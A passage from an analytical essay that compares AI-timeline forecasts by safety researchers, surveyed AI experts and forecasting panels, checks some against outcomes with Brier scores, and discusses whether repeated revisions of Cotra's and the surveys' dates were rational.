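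In the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so knowing an expert's profession does little to predict their forecast. Individuals differed far more. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

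The superforecasters' answers help to test the objection, also raised in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that skill at research does not make someone a good forecaster. Their dates were within three years of those from LEAP's experts, so if researchers' dates are too late, a lack of general forecasting skill is probably not the main reason. However, the superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved much sooner, so they may share the experts' errors about AI.

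In LEAP, the same 264 experts and superforecasters estimated twice, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. The averages conceal larger changes in both directions, as 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

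On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the crowd's predicted dates for general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The users include safety-affiliated forecasters, other AI specialists and interested amateurs, so the change can't be attributed to any one group. The change could even be due entirely to users joining and leaving, which is why *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters instead.

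### Laboratory staff and academics

The important divide may be between people at leading AI companies, who have early access and a financial stake, and people who study AI elsewhere. If many company staff also belong to the safety community, an apparent gap between safety analysts and other researchers could be due to where they work.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including seven research scientists at leading AI companies, four former company researchers and nine academics. Participants broadly agreed that AI would become good at programming and then gradually take over AI research. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth.

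Despite that scepticism, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, which means at least four of the nine academics did. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Company staff who came through those contacts may have been unusually close to the safety community. Field and colleagues did not classify participants by safety affiliation, and with so few people it would have been hard to separate the effect of affiliation from that of employment.

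Anthropic's much larger comparison, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, all surveyed in August 2026. A further survey of 7,613 adults in September put the public figure at 44%.

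Anthropic staff and the public agreed much more about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid takes the agreement about current AI as a sign that access to better models does not explain the gap in forecasts, since access should also affect people's view of what AI can do now.

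This argument is weaker than it sounds, because staff may learn from their access how fast the models improve. Someone who has watched several unreleased models, one after another, could agree with an outsider about today's systems and still have good reason to expect more from next year's. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that staff often get to try models before release and have larger budgets for using AI.

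On average, Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. Ordinary experience of AI seems to explain only part of this 47-point gap. Among Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI, the figure was 40%, so technical work and regular use are associated with about a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from inside knowledge, jobs that are easier to automate, the company's culture or its commercial interest in high expectations.

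Anthropic's researchers also calculated the growth rates implied by people's answers. IT之家 reports medians for 2030 of 5.4% among US adults and 17.1% among Anthropic staff. The staff median is not far below the 20% growth that Cotra associated with transformative AI, although she was describing the world economy. Many Anthropic employees therefore seem to expect something close to transformative AI twenty years before her original median.

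The comparison provides little evidence about whether safety affiliation or employment matters more. Its other group was the general public, with no separate category for academics or machine learning researchers. The two influences are also hard to separate at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had advised Cotra. In a better test, safety researchers and other researchers, from both companies and universities, would answer the same question.

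Industry staff and computer scientists in LEAP gave similar forecasts, which is some evidence against a large divide between companies and universities. But LEAP's industry group was not limited to staff of the few leading laboratories. Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of those laboratories predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, dates that most of the LEAP experts rejected.

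Academics may also be more reluctant to make bold forecasts. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls three groups at a 2017 conference: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists who readily discussed when an intelligence explosion would happen. He attributes the academics' dislike of such talk to the "AI winters", periods when earlier researchers' overpromising had damaged the field's reputation. By 2026 he found people much harder to sort into groups, though academics were still somewhat more cautious. If he is right, some of the academics' later dates reflect a professional habit of avoiding predictions that might embarrass the field, and not only their reading of the evidence.

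## Forecasts that can already be checked

Nobody can check the forecasts for TAI and HLMI yet, but both groups also made narrower forecasts, some of which can be checked now. Surveyed researchers predicted when AI would manage particular tasks. By early 2023 they had been about right on how many tasks it would manage, but often wrong about which ones. Cotra made assumptions about how fast computing and algorithms would improve, and algorithms then improved much faster than she had assumed. AI as a whole improved more slowly in 2025 than the AI Futures Project had expected.

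### The 2016 task forecasts

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. The forecast date for each task is based on between 24 and 52 answers.

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he compared the results with what respondents had expected within five and a half years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that respondents had expected about nine.

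The dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which combines all the answers for each task, and the verdicts are Levermore's.

| Task | Even odds by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No |
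| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe noisy speech in various accents | 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2026 | No |
| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | No |

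Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the researchers scored 0.21.

To keep the calculation simple, Levermore rounded nearly every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, the probabilities the survey had asked about. His verdicts then divide up as follows:

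| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

A quarter of the tasks in the top row were achieved. Most tasks in that row had forecasts between 10% and 49% before rounding, so this is about what a well-calibrated group would get and doesn't mean the researchers were too cautious.

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. He also rescored their forecasts as if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gives about 0.27, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, which gives 0.29. Both are worse than their actual score of 0.21, so the researchers were not clearly too early or too late overall.

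The researchers' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than what a simple guess would have achieved. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks, guessed that 9 of the 32 would be done, and gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The rounding does not explain this small difference. The researchers also score 0.22 if their probabilities at five and a half years are read off a straight line drawn between the years they gave for each probability.

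Levermore found some evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest, because randomly swapping their forecasts between tasks worsened their score to 0.31. But he tried only one random arrangement, and the average over all possible arrangements is about 0.27. The researchers' ranking of the tasks was therefore better than random, but it improved their score very little because AI did not achieve several of the tasks they thought likely.

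Four tasks with forecast odds of even or better were not achieved, and all of them involve games or robots: Angry Birds, StarCraft II, laundry, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Six tasks were achieved despite a rounded forecast of only 10%, and five of those involve language or code. The forecast total was right partly because AI progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster than expected in language and code.

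This pattern of errors matters for the main forecasts because the milestones depend on different tasks. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones such as folding laundry. An Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's programming milestone, doesn't require robots. If the pattern continued, researchers would tend to predict HLMI too early and the milestones the safety community now forecasts too late.

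### Disputed verdicts

Another judge could reach a different total. Levermore's own 90% range was 7 to 15 completed tasks. He thought his total was probably too low because he counted only achievements that laboratories had made public, while the survey was about what a laboratory could do if it tried.

The verdict on the school essay may have depended on the cut-off date. The task required an essay that would earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors, and Levermore judged that AI could not yet do this in February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month. In the forum version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities seemed to have been fully developed by February, but he left his verdicts unchanged because revising them would have broken his rules. If GPT-4 met the standard, AI could write the essay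 about three years before the survey's combined date of 2026.

The StarCraft II forecast is disputed for a different reason. The task listed by Grace and colleagues requires a system to play from a video of the screen and win at least half its games against the best humans. AlphaStar was already playing very well before Cotra wrote her report, and many people would say that AI had mastered the game. Levermore counted the forecast as a failure, but someone who ignores the video condition might count it as a success for the researchers.

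Levermore also scored only the half of respondents who had answered in years. The other half had given probabilities for periods of ten years or more, and the first of those periods did not end until 2026. Respondents who answered in years gave AI a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, compared with 27.5% from those who answered in probabilities. The second group's forecasts might therefore prove more cautious.

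### Task forecasts in later surveys

Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks have moved both earlier and later since 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the survey from late 2019, found earlier dates for several near-term tasks than the 2016 survey had. But when Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2022 and 2023 results, the dates for 15 had moved later. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier.

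Some of the later dates result from the survey method. The fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so the combined date can never lie in the past. The organisers kept asking about tasks whether or not they thought AI had already done them. For poker, the combined date in the 2016 survey was 2020, and Levermore counted the task as done by February 2023. The October 2023 survey could still only produce a later date, even if every respondent knew that AI had already succeeded.

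Other dates moved later because they had passed without AI reaching the milestone. The 2016 forecast for robots folding laundry was 2022, so anyone who thought in 2023 that robots still could not do it properly could not give that date again.

Dates for the hardest tasks also changed, some to later and some to earlier. One task is to explore a virtual world and work out the equations that govern it. Researchers gave AI even odds of doing this by about 2031 in the 2016 survey and 2035 in the 2023 survey. The date for proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal moved from about 2060 to 2045. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents also expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a good machine learning paper, and 27 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

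The mathematics forecasts now look much too late. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. The survey's task requires AI to produce publishable theorems routinely and without help, including choosing what to prove. Journals have not had time to judge the manuscripts, but if enough of them meet that standard, AI achieved the task about 19 years earlier than researchers forecast in 2023 and more than 30 years earlier than they forecast in 2016.

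A model that can do this could almost certainly match the best students in the Putnam too, which would make the 2050 date forecast in 2016 at least 24 years too late. In Levermore's analysis, however, the Putnam forecast improved the researchers' score, because they had given AI little chance of success by 2023 and it had not yet succeeded. Until the event happens, a Brier score taken on one date cannot show whether a forecast is slightly or decades too late. The researchers could score noticeably worse if Levermore's analysis were repeated today.

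The 2023 survey added several practical tasks, including building a website that takes payments, with a secure connection to a payment system, without further human help. Researchers gave AI at least even odds of doing this by 2028. Greenblatt reports that AI systems in 2026 often completed very large programming jobs, which suggests that they can already build such a site. But his claim covers work that a computer can easily check, and the security of a payment system is hard to check automatically. AI has probably done this task early, though a strict judge might want a security audit first.

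### The inputs to Cotra's model

Cotra's model depends on effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Its growth has four parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in the length of training runs × growth in algorithmic efficiency

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The comparison comes from John Crox, who in 2025 used figures from Epoch AI to grade Davidson's extension of Cotra's model.

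She was close on how quickly computation would get cheaper and on spending, so she largely anticipated the huge investment in data centres. She did not allow for longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at roughly 30% a year. Epoch AI puts it at about 200%, which means the same amount of computation goes three times as far each year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

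The difference compounds quickly. A tenfold gain in effective compute takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 1.8 years at the slower rate and 1 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 0.97 years at the faster one. Progress that would take 30 years at the slower rate, from 2020 to 2050, would therefore take about 16 at the faster one, ending in about 2036.

Cotra used image-recognition systems as her guide to algorithmic progress but assumed slower progress than they had shown. To separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of relying on image recognition, the table keeps growth in physical computation at Epoch AI's 3.6-fold a year and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

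| Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a tenfold gain | Years needed instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7-fold | 1.5 | 25 |
| 1.7-fold a year (image-recognition trend) | 6.1-fold | 1.3 | 21 |
| 3-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 10.7-fold | 0.97 | 16 |

Using the image-recognition trend without slowing it down would have removed less than half of Cotra's error. The larger problem was the trend itself, which was a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten explains that researchers had already found the easy improvements for the image-recognition test, while large language models still had much room to improve.

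Epoch AI's rate is uncertain too. Measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and nobody knows which kind best represents the tasks that would make an AI transformative. It is much more certain that Cotra's rate was too low than that any particular replacement is correct. A date of 2036 calculated from a threefold rate could easily be wrong by several years.

The figure of 3.6 refers to two different quantities in the comparison. It is both Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute and Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical computation alone, before any gain from algorithms. Confusing the two would make Cotra's assumption look almost exactly right.

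For the medium-horizon anchor, the growth rates Cotra assumed after 2025 combine to about 2.6-fold a year, so the 3.6-fold rate can apply only to the earlier years, when she expected spending to rise quickly. At 2.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold between 12 and 13 times in 30 years. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would produce the same increase in about 12 years, which gives 2032 instead of 2036. But growth that fast could not last, because the cost of the largest training run would soon reach Cotra's spending ceiling. The calculation shows how sensitive the date is to the growth rate and shouldn't be read as a corrected forecast.

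### Would a better growth rate have fixed the forecast?

Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's model very close to the dates people now expect. Crox's recalculation seems to support this. When he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The correction would have had much less effect on Cotra's original model. If algorithms improved threefold every year, they would reach her thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in 2026 instead of 2040. After that, only cheaper hardware and larger budgets could make the training run affordable. In the earlier worked example, this happens in 2045, five years after algorithms stop improving, so reaching the limit sooner would not change the date. The median for the long-horizon anchor would not change either. Together these two anchors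 carry half the weight in her forecast.

Cotra would therefore have needed a higher limit as well as a faster rate. She may well have set the limit too low. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, they are already close to her thousandfold limit, and progress shows no clear sign of stopping.

Crox's date of 2030 also does not test the model against events, because his inputs include projections of what AI companies will do over the next few years as well as measurements of what they have done. Astral Codex Ten observes that 2030 fits the current mood, but this agreement would be reassuring only if current opinion were known to be right.

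Nobody has been able to measure the other half of Cotra's calculation, the amount of computation TAI needs. Astral Codex Ten argues that recent AI systems rule out her short-horizon anchor, because they are not transformative even though they can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours. It also argues that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into shorter ones, which would make the longest horizons unnecessary.

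The argument against Cotra's short-horizon anchor rests on a confusion between two meanings of "horizon". METR uses the word for the length of task an AI system can complete, while Cotra uses it for the length of a training example. Developers train language models largely on examples about a second long, and these models can now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this favours the short-horizon anchor, because it suggests that training on short examples can produce the ability to do long tasks. The evidence is mixed, however, because developers now also train models on longer tasks.

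If the measured growth in effective compute continues, this disagreement about what TAI requires will make less difference to the forecast date. The medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 10 million. Effective compute takes nearly 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, but about seven years at 10.7-fold a year.

### The LEAP panel's early results

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, asked its members to forecast specific test results, which are easier to score than the 2016 tasks. In 2025 its median forecast for hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14%. AI systems reached 33%.

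The panel also seems to have been too cautious about FrontierMath, a set of problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%.

Four years before that deadline, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The experts had forecast scores on the three easier tiers. A model that solves nearly all the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the easier ones, so the most optimistic quarter of the panel looks most accurate.

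Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems. A panellist who suspected such errors could reasonably have expected scores to stall well below 100%. But such suspicions can't explain why the median expert thought a score of 75% would take until 2030.

These results do not show that the panel's other forecasts are equally cautious. Most of the others concern the use of AI, such as the share of working hours in which people use it or the share of electricity it consumes, and cannot be checked until 2030. AI can do far better than expected on a mathematics test while companies adopt it no faster than the panel predicted.

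The experts expected faster progress than the public did on most questions. Their FrontierMath forecasts were still wrong, but by less than the public's, so expertise seems to have helped.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project instead overestimated the pace of progress. When it graded the part of *AI 2027* that covered 2025, it found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. It later put the figure nearer 75%.

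If AI continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, a development two years away in the scenario would take a little over three years. At 75%, it would take about two years and eight months. Because the scenario begins in 2025, that delay is enough to move events from 2027 to 2028.

The grading does not mean that the authors' median forecasts failed, since several authors already expected reality to be slower than their story. The project also graded itself. The revision from 65% to 75% shows that the result depends partly on which measurements the graders use and when they grade.

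The AI Futures Project's error was smaller than Cotra's, but its question was easier, so the comparison does not show that the group is better at forecasting. Measured in tenfold gains, Cotra's assumed 3.6-fold growth was about 54% of the actual pace. The pace in *AI 2027* was about 1.5 times the actual one on the first grading, or 1.3 times on the second. However, Cotra was forecasting the growth of a single input over many years, and she wrote before ChatGPT existed. The AI Futures Project was forecasting the abilities of AI systems less than a year ahead and could start from much better data.

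Both groups also gave some probability to very early dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and that year passed without general agreement that it had arrived. In the 2020 LessWrong thread, a forecast apparently by Kokotajlo gave human-level AGI roughly a one in three chance by 2026. If 2026 also ends without such agreement, that forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the researchers' forecast. The lower score favours the researchers only slightly, because ruling out HLMI for the next thousand years would have scored better still.

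## How far each group's dates moved after 2020, and what that shows about calibration

Cotra and the surveyed researchers both moved their dates much earlier after 2020, but at different times. Cotra took ten years off her median before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The surveys' median moved by only a year or two between 2016 and 2022, then by 17 years over the next two and a half years. Which group moved further overall depends on the measure and on which later safety-community forecast one uses.

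| Forecast | Median date | Years remaining | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI, 2020 | 2050 | 30 | 15% |
| Cotra, TAI, 2022 | 2040 | 18 | 35% |
| Survey, HLMI, 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 22% |
| Survey, HLMI, 2022 | 2059 | 37 | about 19% |
| Survey, HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | 24 | about 28% |
| Survey, HLMI, late 2024 | 2042 | 18 | about a third |

The survey medians come from Portfolio. Using the recalculated 2022 date of 2060 would add a year to that row. The survey figures in the last column are rough estimates that assume probability rises in a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The year 2036 is 9/20 of the way between them, so the estimate is 10 + 40 × 9/20 = 28%. The estimate for late 2024 assumes that the 10% date stayed within a year of 2027.

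The surveys' dates moved by 17 years between 2022 and late 2024, more than the ten years Cotra's moved between 2020 and 2022. But Cotra's probability of arrival by 2036 rose more, by 20 percentage points compared with about 15 for the surveys, which roughly tripled her odds and roughly doubled the surveys' odds.

The two measures disagree because the 2022 respondents spread their probability over many years. They assigned only about 1.3 percentage points to each year between their 10% and 50% dates, whereas Cotra in 2020 assigned about 2.5 to each year between 2036 and 2050. When a forecast is as flat as the respondents' was, a modest change of opinion moves the median by many years.

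The changes look largest when measured in years remaining, because that number falls as time passes even if the predicted date stays the same. The surveys' figure fell by eight years between 2016 and 2022, and six of those years were due to the passing of time.

Forecasters can also change their minds without their dates moving much. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, which implies roughly 7% by 2022. If researchers' views had otherwise stayed the same, the passage of those years without HLMI should have moved their median about three years later than in 2016, to 2064. The median in the 2022 survey was 2059 or 2060, so researchers probably expected slightly faster progress than before.

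The choice of a later safety forecast matters just as much. Measured from 2020 to 2022, Cotra's median moved ten years earlier, while the surveys' moved about 18, from roughly 2060 to 2042. By 2025 her median for a weaker milestone was 2031 or 2032. Adding two years for TAI, as one forum participant did, gives a TAI median of 2033 or 2034. That is 16 or 17 years earlier than her 2020 median, nearly the same shift as the surveys'.

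Kokotajlo's forecast moved much less, from 2034 for human-level AGI to 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because his first date was already early. Citing him alone could make safety forecasters look steady.

### Why a steady forecast can be a bad one

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave 2050 as his median date for TAI, and that he has read nothing about AI since. His date has moved less than anyone's in either group, but only because he ignored six years of evidence. If TAI does arrive in about 2050, his forecast will have been right by luck.

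Frank's steadiness doesn't prove that he is badly calibrated either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. A better forecaster, who looks at the clouds, might say 5% one day and 80% the next. Both can be well calibrated, but only the changing forecasts help people decide when to take an umbrella.

People still tend to treat revisions as failures. When the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025, a reader of its blog called the change from 2027 to 2031 so drastic that they now trusted the forecasters less. Kokotajlo told another reader that his own forecast had moved by closer to two years. The complaint has some basis, since a big revision can mean the earlier forecast was careless. But if forecasters lose trust whenever they change their minds, they have a reason to ignore evidence.

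### The rule for rational revisions

Rational revisions have to be unpredictable on average. If Cotra had expected in 2020 that her probability of TAI by 2036 would average 35% two years later, she should have said 35% at once. With p₀ as today's probability and p₁ as tomorrow's:

expected value of p₁ = p₀

This rule requires a forecaster's possible rises and falls to balance when each is weighted by its probability, but it doesn't limit how far the forecaster may move. For example, someone at 15% can see a one in five chance of rising to 35% and a four in five chance of falling to 10% (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%).

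The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that needs no knowledge of what evidence the forecaster saw. They compare two quantities:

movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest when the forecaster gives a probability of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is sure either way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for anyone who revises by the rules of probability, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, which is how much they expect to learn.

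They illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and keeps estimating the chance of two heads:

| Tosses | Estimated chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, then 50%, then 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, then 50%, then 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, then 0%, then 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, then 0%, then 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. The person moves much more than average in two of the cases and much less in the other two, although all four sets of estimates are rational. A single case can therefore differ a lot from the average even when the person has made no mistake.

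This result implies that forecasters who learn a lot must change their probabilities and should, on average, become more certain, so small movement is not in itself a sign of good forecasting. Someone whose probability swings back and forth for years and ends up near where it began has probably been reacting to noise.

Real forecasters change their forecasts a little too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event also tended to do so for others, which suggests that overreacting is partly a personal trait.

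### Testing Cotra's revision

For a single revision, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty has a simple form:

excess movement = (p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives p₁² − 2p₀p₁ + p₀² − p₀ + p₀² + p₁ − p₁². The p₁² terms cancel, and what remains factorises:

excess movement = (p₁ − p₀)(1 − 2p₀)

When Cotra made her 2020 forecast, p₀ was fixed and the expected value of p₁ − p₀ was zero, so the expected excess was zero too. Her actual revisions give:

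| Forecast | Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| TAI by 2050 | 50% to 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Cotra's probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which made her less certain, because 35% is closer to even odds. The formula gives a positive excess whenever someone moves towards 50% from below, however good the reason, so a positive excess doesn't by itself show overreaction. The surveys' rise from about 19% to about a third was also a move towards 50%, and it gives an excess of about 0.09.

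The zero for 2050 is even less informative. When p₀ is 50%, the factor (1 − 2p₀) is zero, so the result would have been the same if Cotra had moved to 99% or to 1%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test cannot detect a mistake in a revision that starts from 50%.

One revision is far too little evidence for this test. A forecast that starts at 15% has an expected total movement of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 by the time the outcome is clear. Because movement can't be negative, it can reach 2.55 in at most 5% of cases, or the average would be higher than 0.1275. Cotra's revision contributed 0.04. Augenblick and Rabin also have a more sensitive test that averages over many revisions, but they recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions as large as Cotra's.

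The excess of 0.14 could also disappear or grow, so the same 2022 revision can belong to a sequence with too much movement or too little. If Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 fell from 35% to zero in many small steps, those steps would add almost no movement while removing 0.2275 of uncertainty, and her total excess would be about −0.09. If TAI arrived suddenly while she was still at 35%, the total would be about +0.34.

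Small movements are even harder to criticise with this method. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he avoids one, his chances rise slightly each day until he wins, and total movement is close to zero even though every estimate was right. Researchers whose probability hardly changed between 2016 and 2022 might likewise have been right to treat each year's news as minor. They might also have ignored important news, since someone who misses a signal entirely still passes the test.

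The method doesn't work on the dates people usually quote, because dates lack the fixed range, from 0 to 1, that makes a large movement in probability recognisable. A ten-year shift is small for a forecaster who thinks AI could come in 2030 or in 2300, but very large for one who had been sure it would come in the 2050s. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without information about scale, any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person. Medians have the same problem, so neither Cotra's ten-year shift nor the surveys' 17-year shift can be called excessive without the probabilities behind them.

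### Repeated revisions in one direction

A better criticism of both groups seems to be that they broke the rule that forecast revisions should be unpredictable. The surveys' median date moved earlier in every round, and Cotra moved hers earlier twice. If the revisions kept going in the same direction, both groups could perhaps have anticipated them.

Carlsmith examined this kind of complaint in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He was writing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but his argument also applies to dates. He points out that the direction of a revision is often predictable. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should expect to become more confident after opening the newspaper. They are still right to stay at 99% until then, because the 99% chance of rising by one point is balanced by a 1% chance of falling by 99 points.

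Under the rule, people should give at most a 1/x chance that their own probability will grow x-fold. Cotra's rise from 15% to 35% was a factor of 2.3, so in 2020 she could consistently have given it a chance of up to 43%, which makes it an ordinary surprise at most. Her later change, roughly fivefold for 2031–2032, should have had at most a one in five chance if the milestone had stayed the same, but part of it came from the easier milestone.

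Carlsmith also argues that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. In 2020 Cotra thought TAI by 2036 was unlikely, so she should have expected her probability to shrink gradually as 2036 approached, with a small chance of a big jump upwards. One rise is consistent with that, but Carlsmith calls several in a row a red flag.

He allows an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If the river is safe, there will be a sign one mile ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is now 8%, and you should expect it to rise to 10%, because the sign probably won't appear. You still expect to survive.

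Cotra's 2020 model gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually produce TAI. She could therefore have predicted in 2020 that her probability of TAI by 2036 should rise if scaling kept working. But the rise would have been small, because removing all of the 20% doubt would have taken her from 15% to at most 15/0.8, or about 19%. Her other reasons for moving to 35% came mostly from rethinking what TAI requires.

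A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that repeated revisions in one direction aren't always irrational. Economists have found that financial markets seem to make the same mistake about interest rates year after year. The reader argued that rational people can do this when part of what they are forecasting changes slowly and never settles around a fixed level. Algorithmic progress may be similar. A forecaster who starts with too low a rate and treats each fast year as partly luck will revise it upwards repeatedly. The pattern looks predictable afterwards, but the forecaster didn't know at the time that the next year would also be fast. This is a fair defence of two or three revisions, but it weakens with each one, because a good forecaster should eventually notice the pattern and make a larger correction.

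*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from experiments and from betting and financial markets that people revise their beliefs too much when a signal is weak and too little when it is strong. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 were strong signals, the researchers may have responded too gradually, moving their dates by 12 years in 2023 and another five in 2024. The AI Futures Project publishes new dates every few months, often after one new model or measurement, so its forecasters may be more likely to overreact to weak signals. Both suggestions are speculative. AI also improved a great deal during 2024, and the researchers could reasonably have moved their dates again for that reason.

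There are too few revisions to settle the matter. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland, the forecasters with the most revisions, don't show a steady drift. They moved their dates later in December 2025 and earlier in April 2026.

Even these few revisions aren't independent evidence, because nearly everyone who moved their dates earlier in 2023 was reacting to the same language models. If those models are a poor guide to transformative AI, the researchers and the safety analysts will have been wrong for the same reason. The rule about revisions also doesn't apply to the survey medians, because it concerns one forecaster's successive opinions and the surveys question new people each time.

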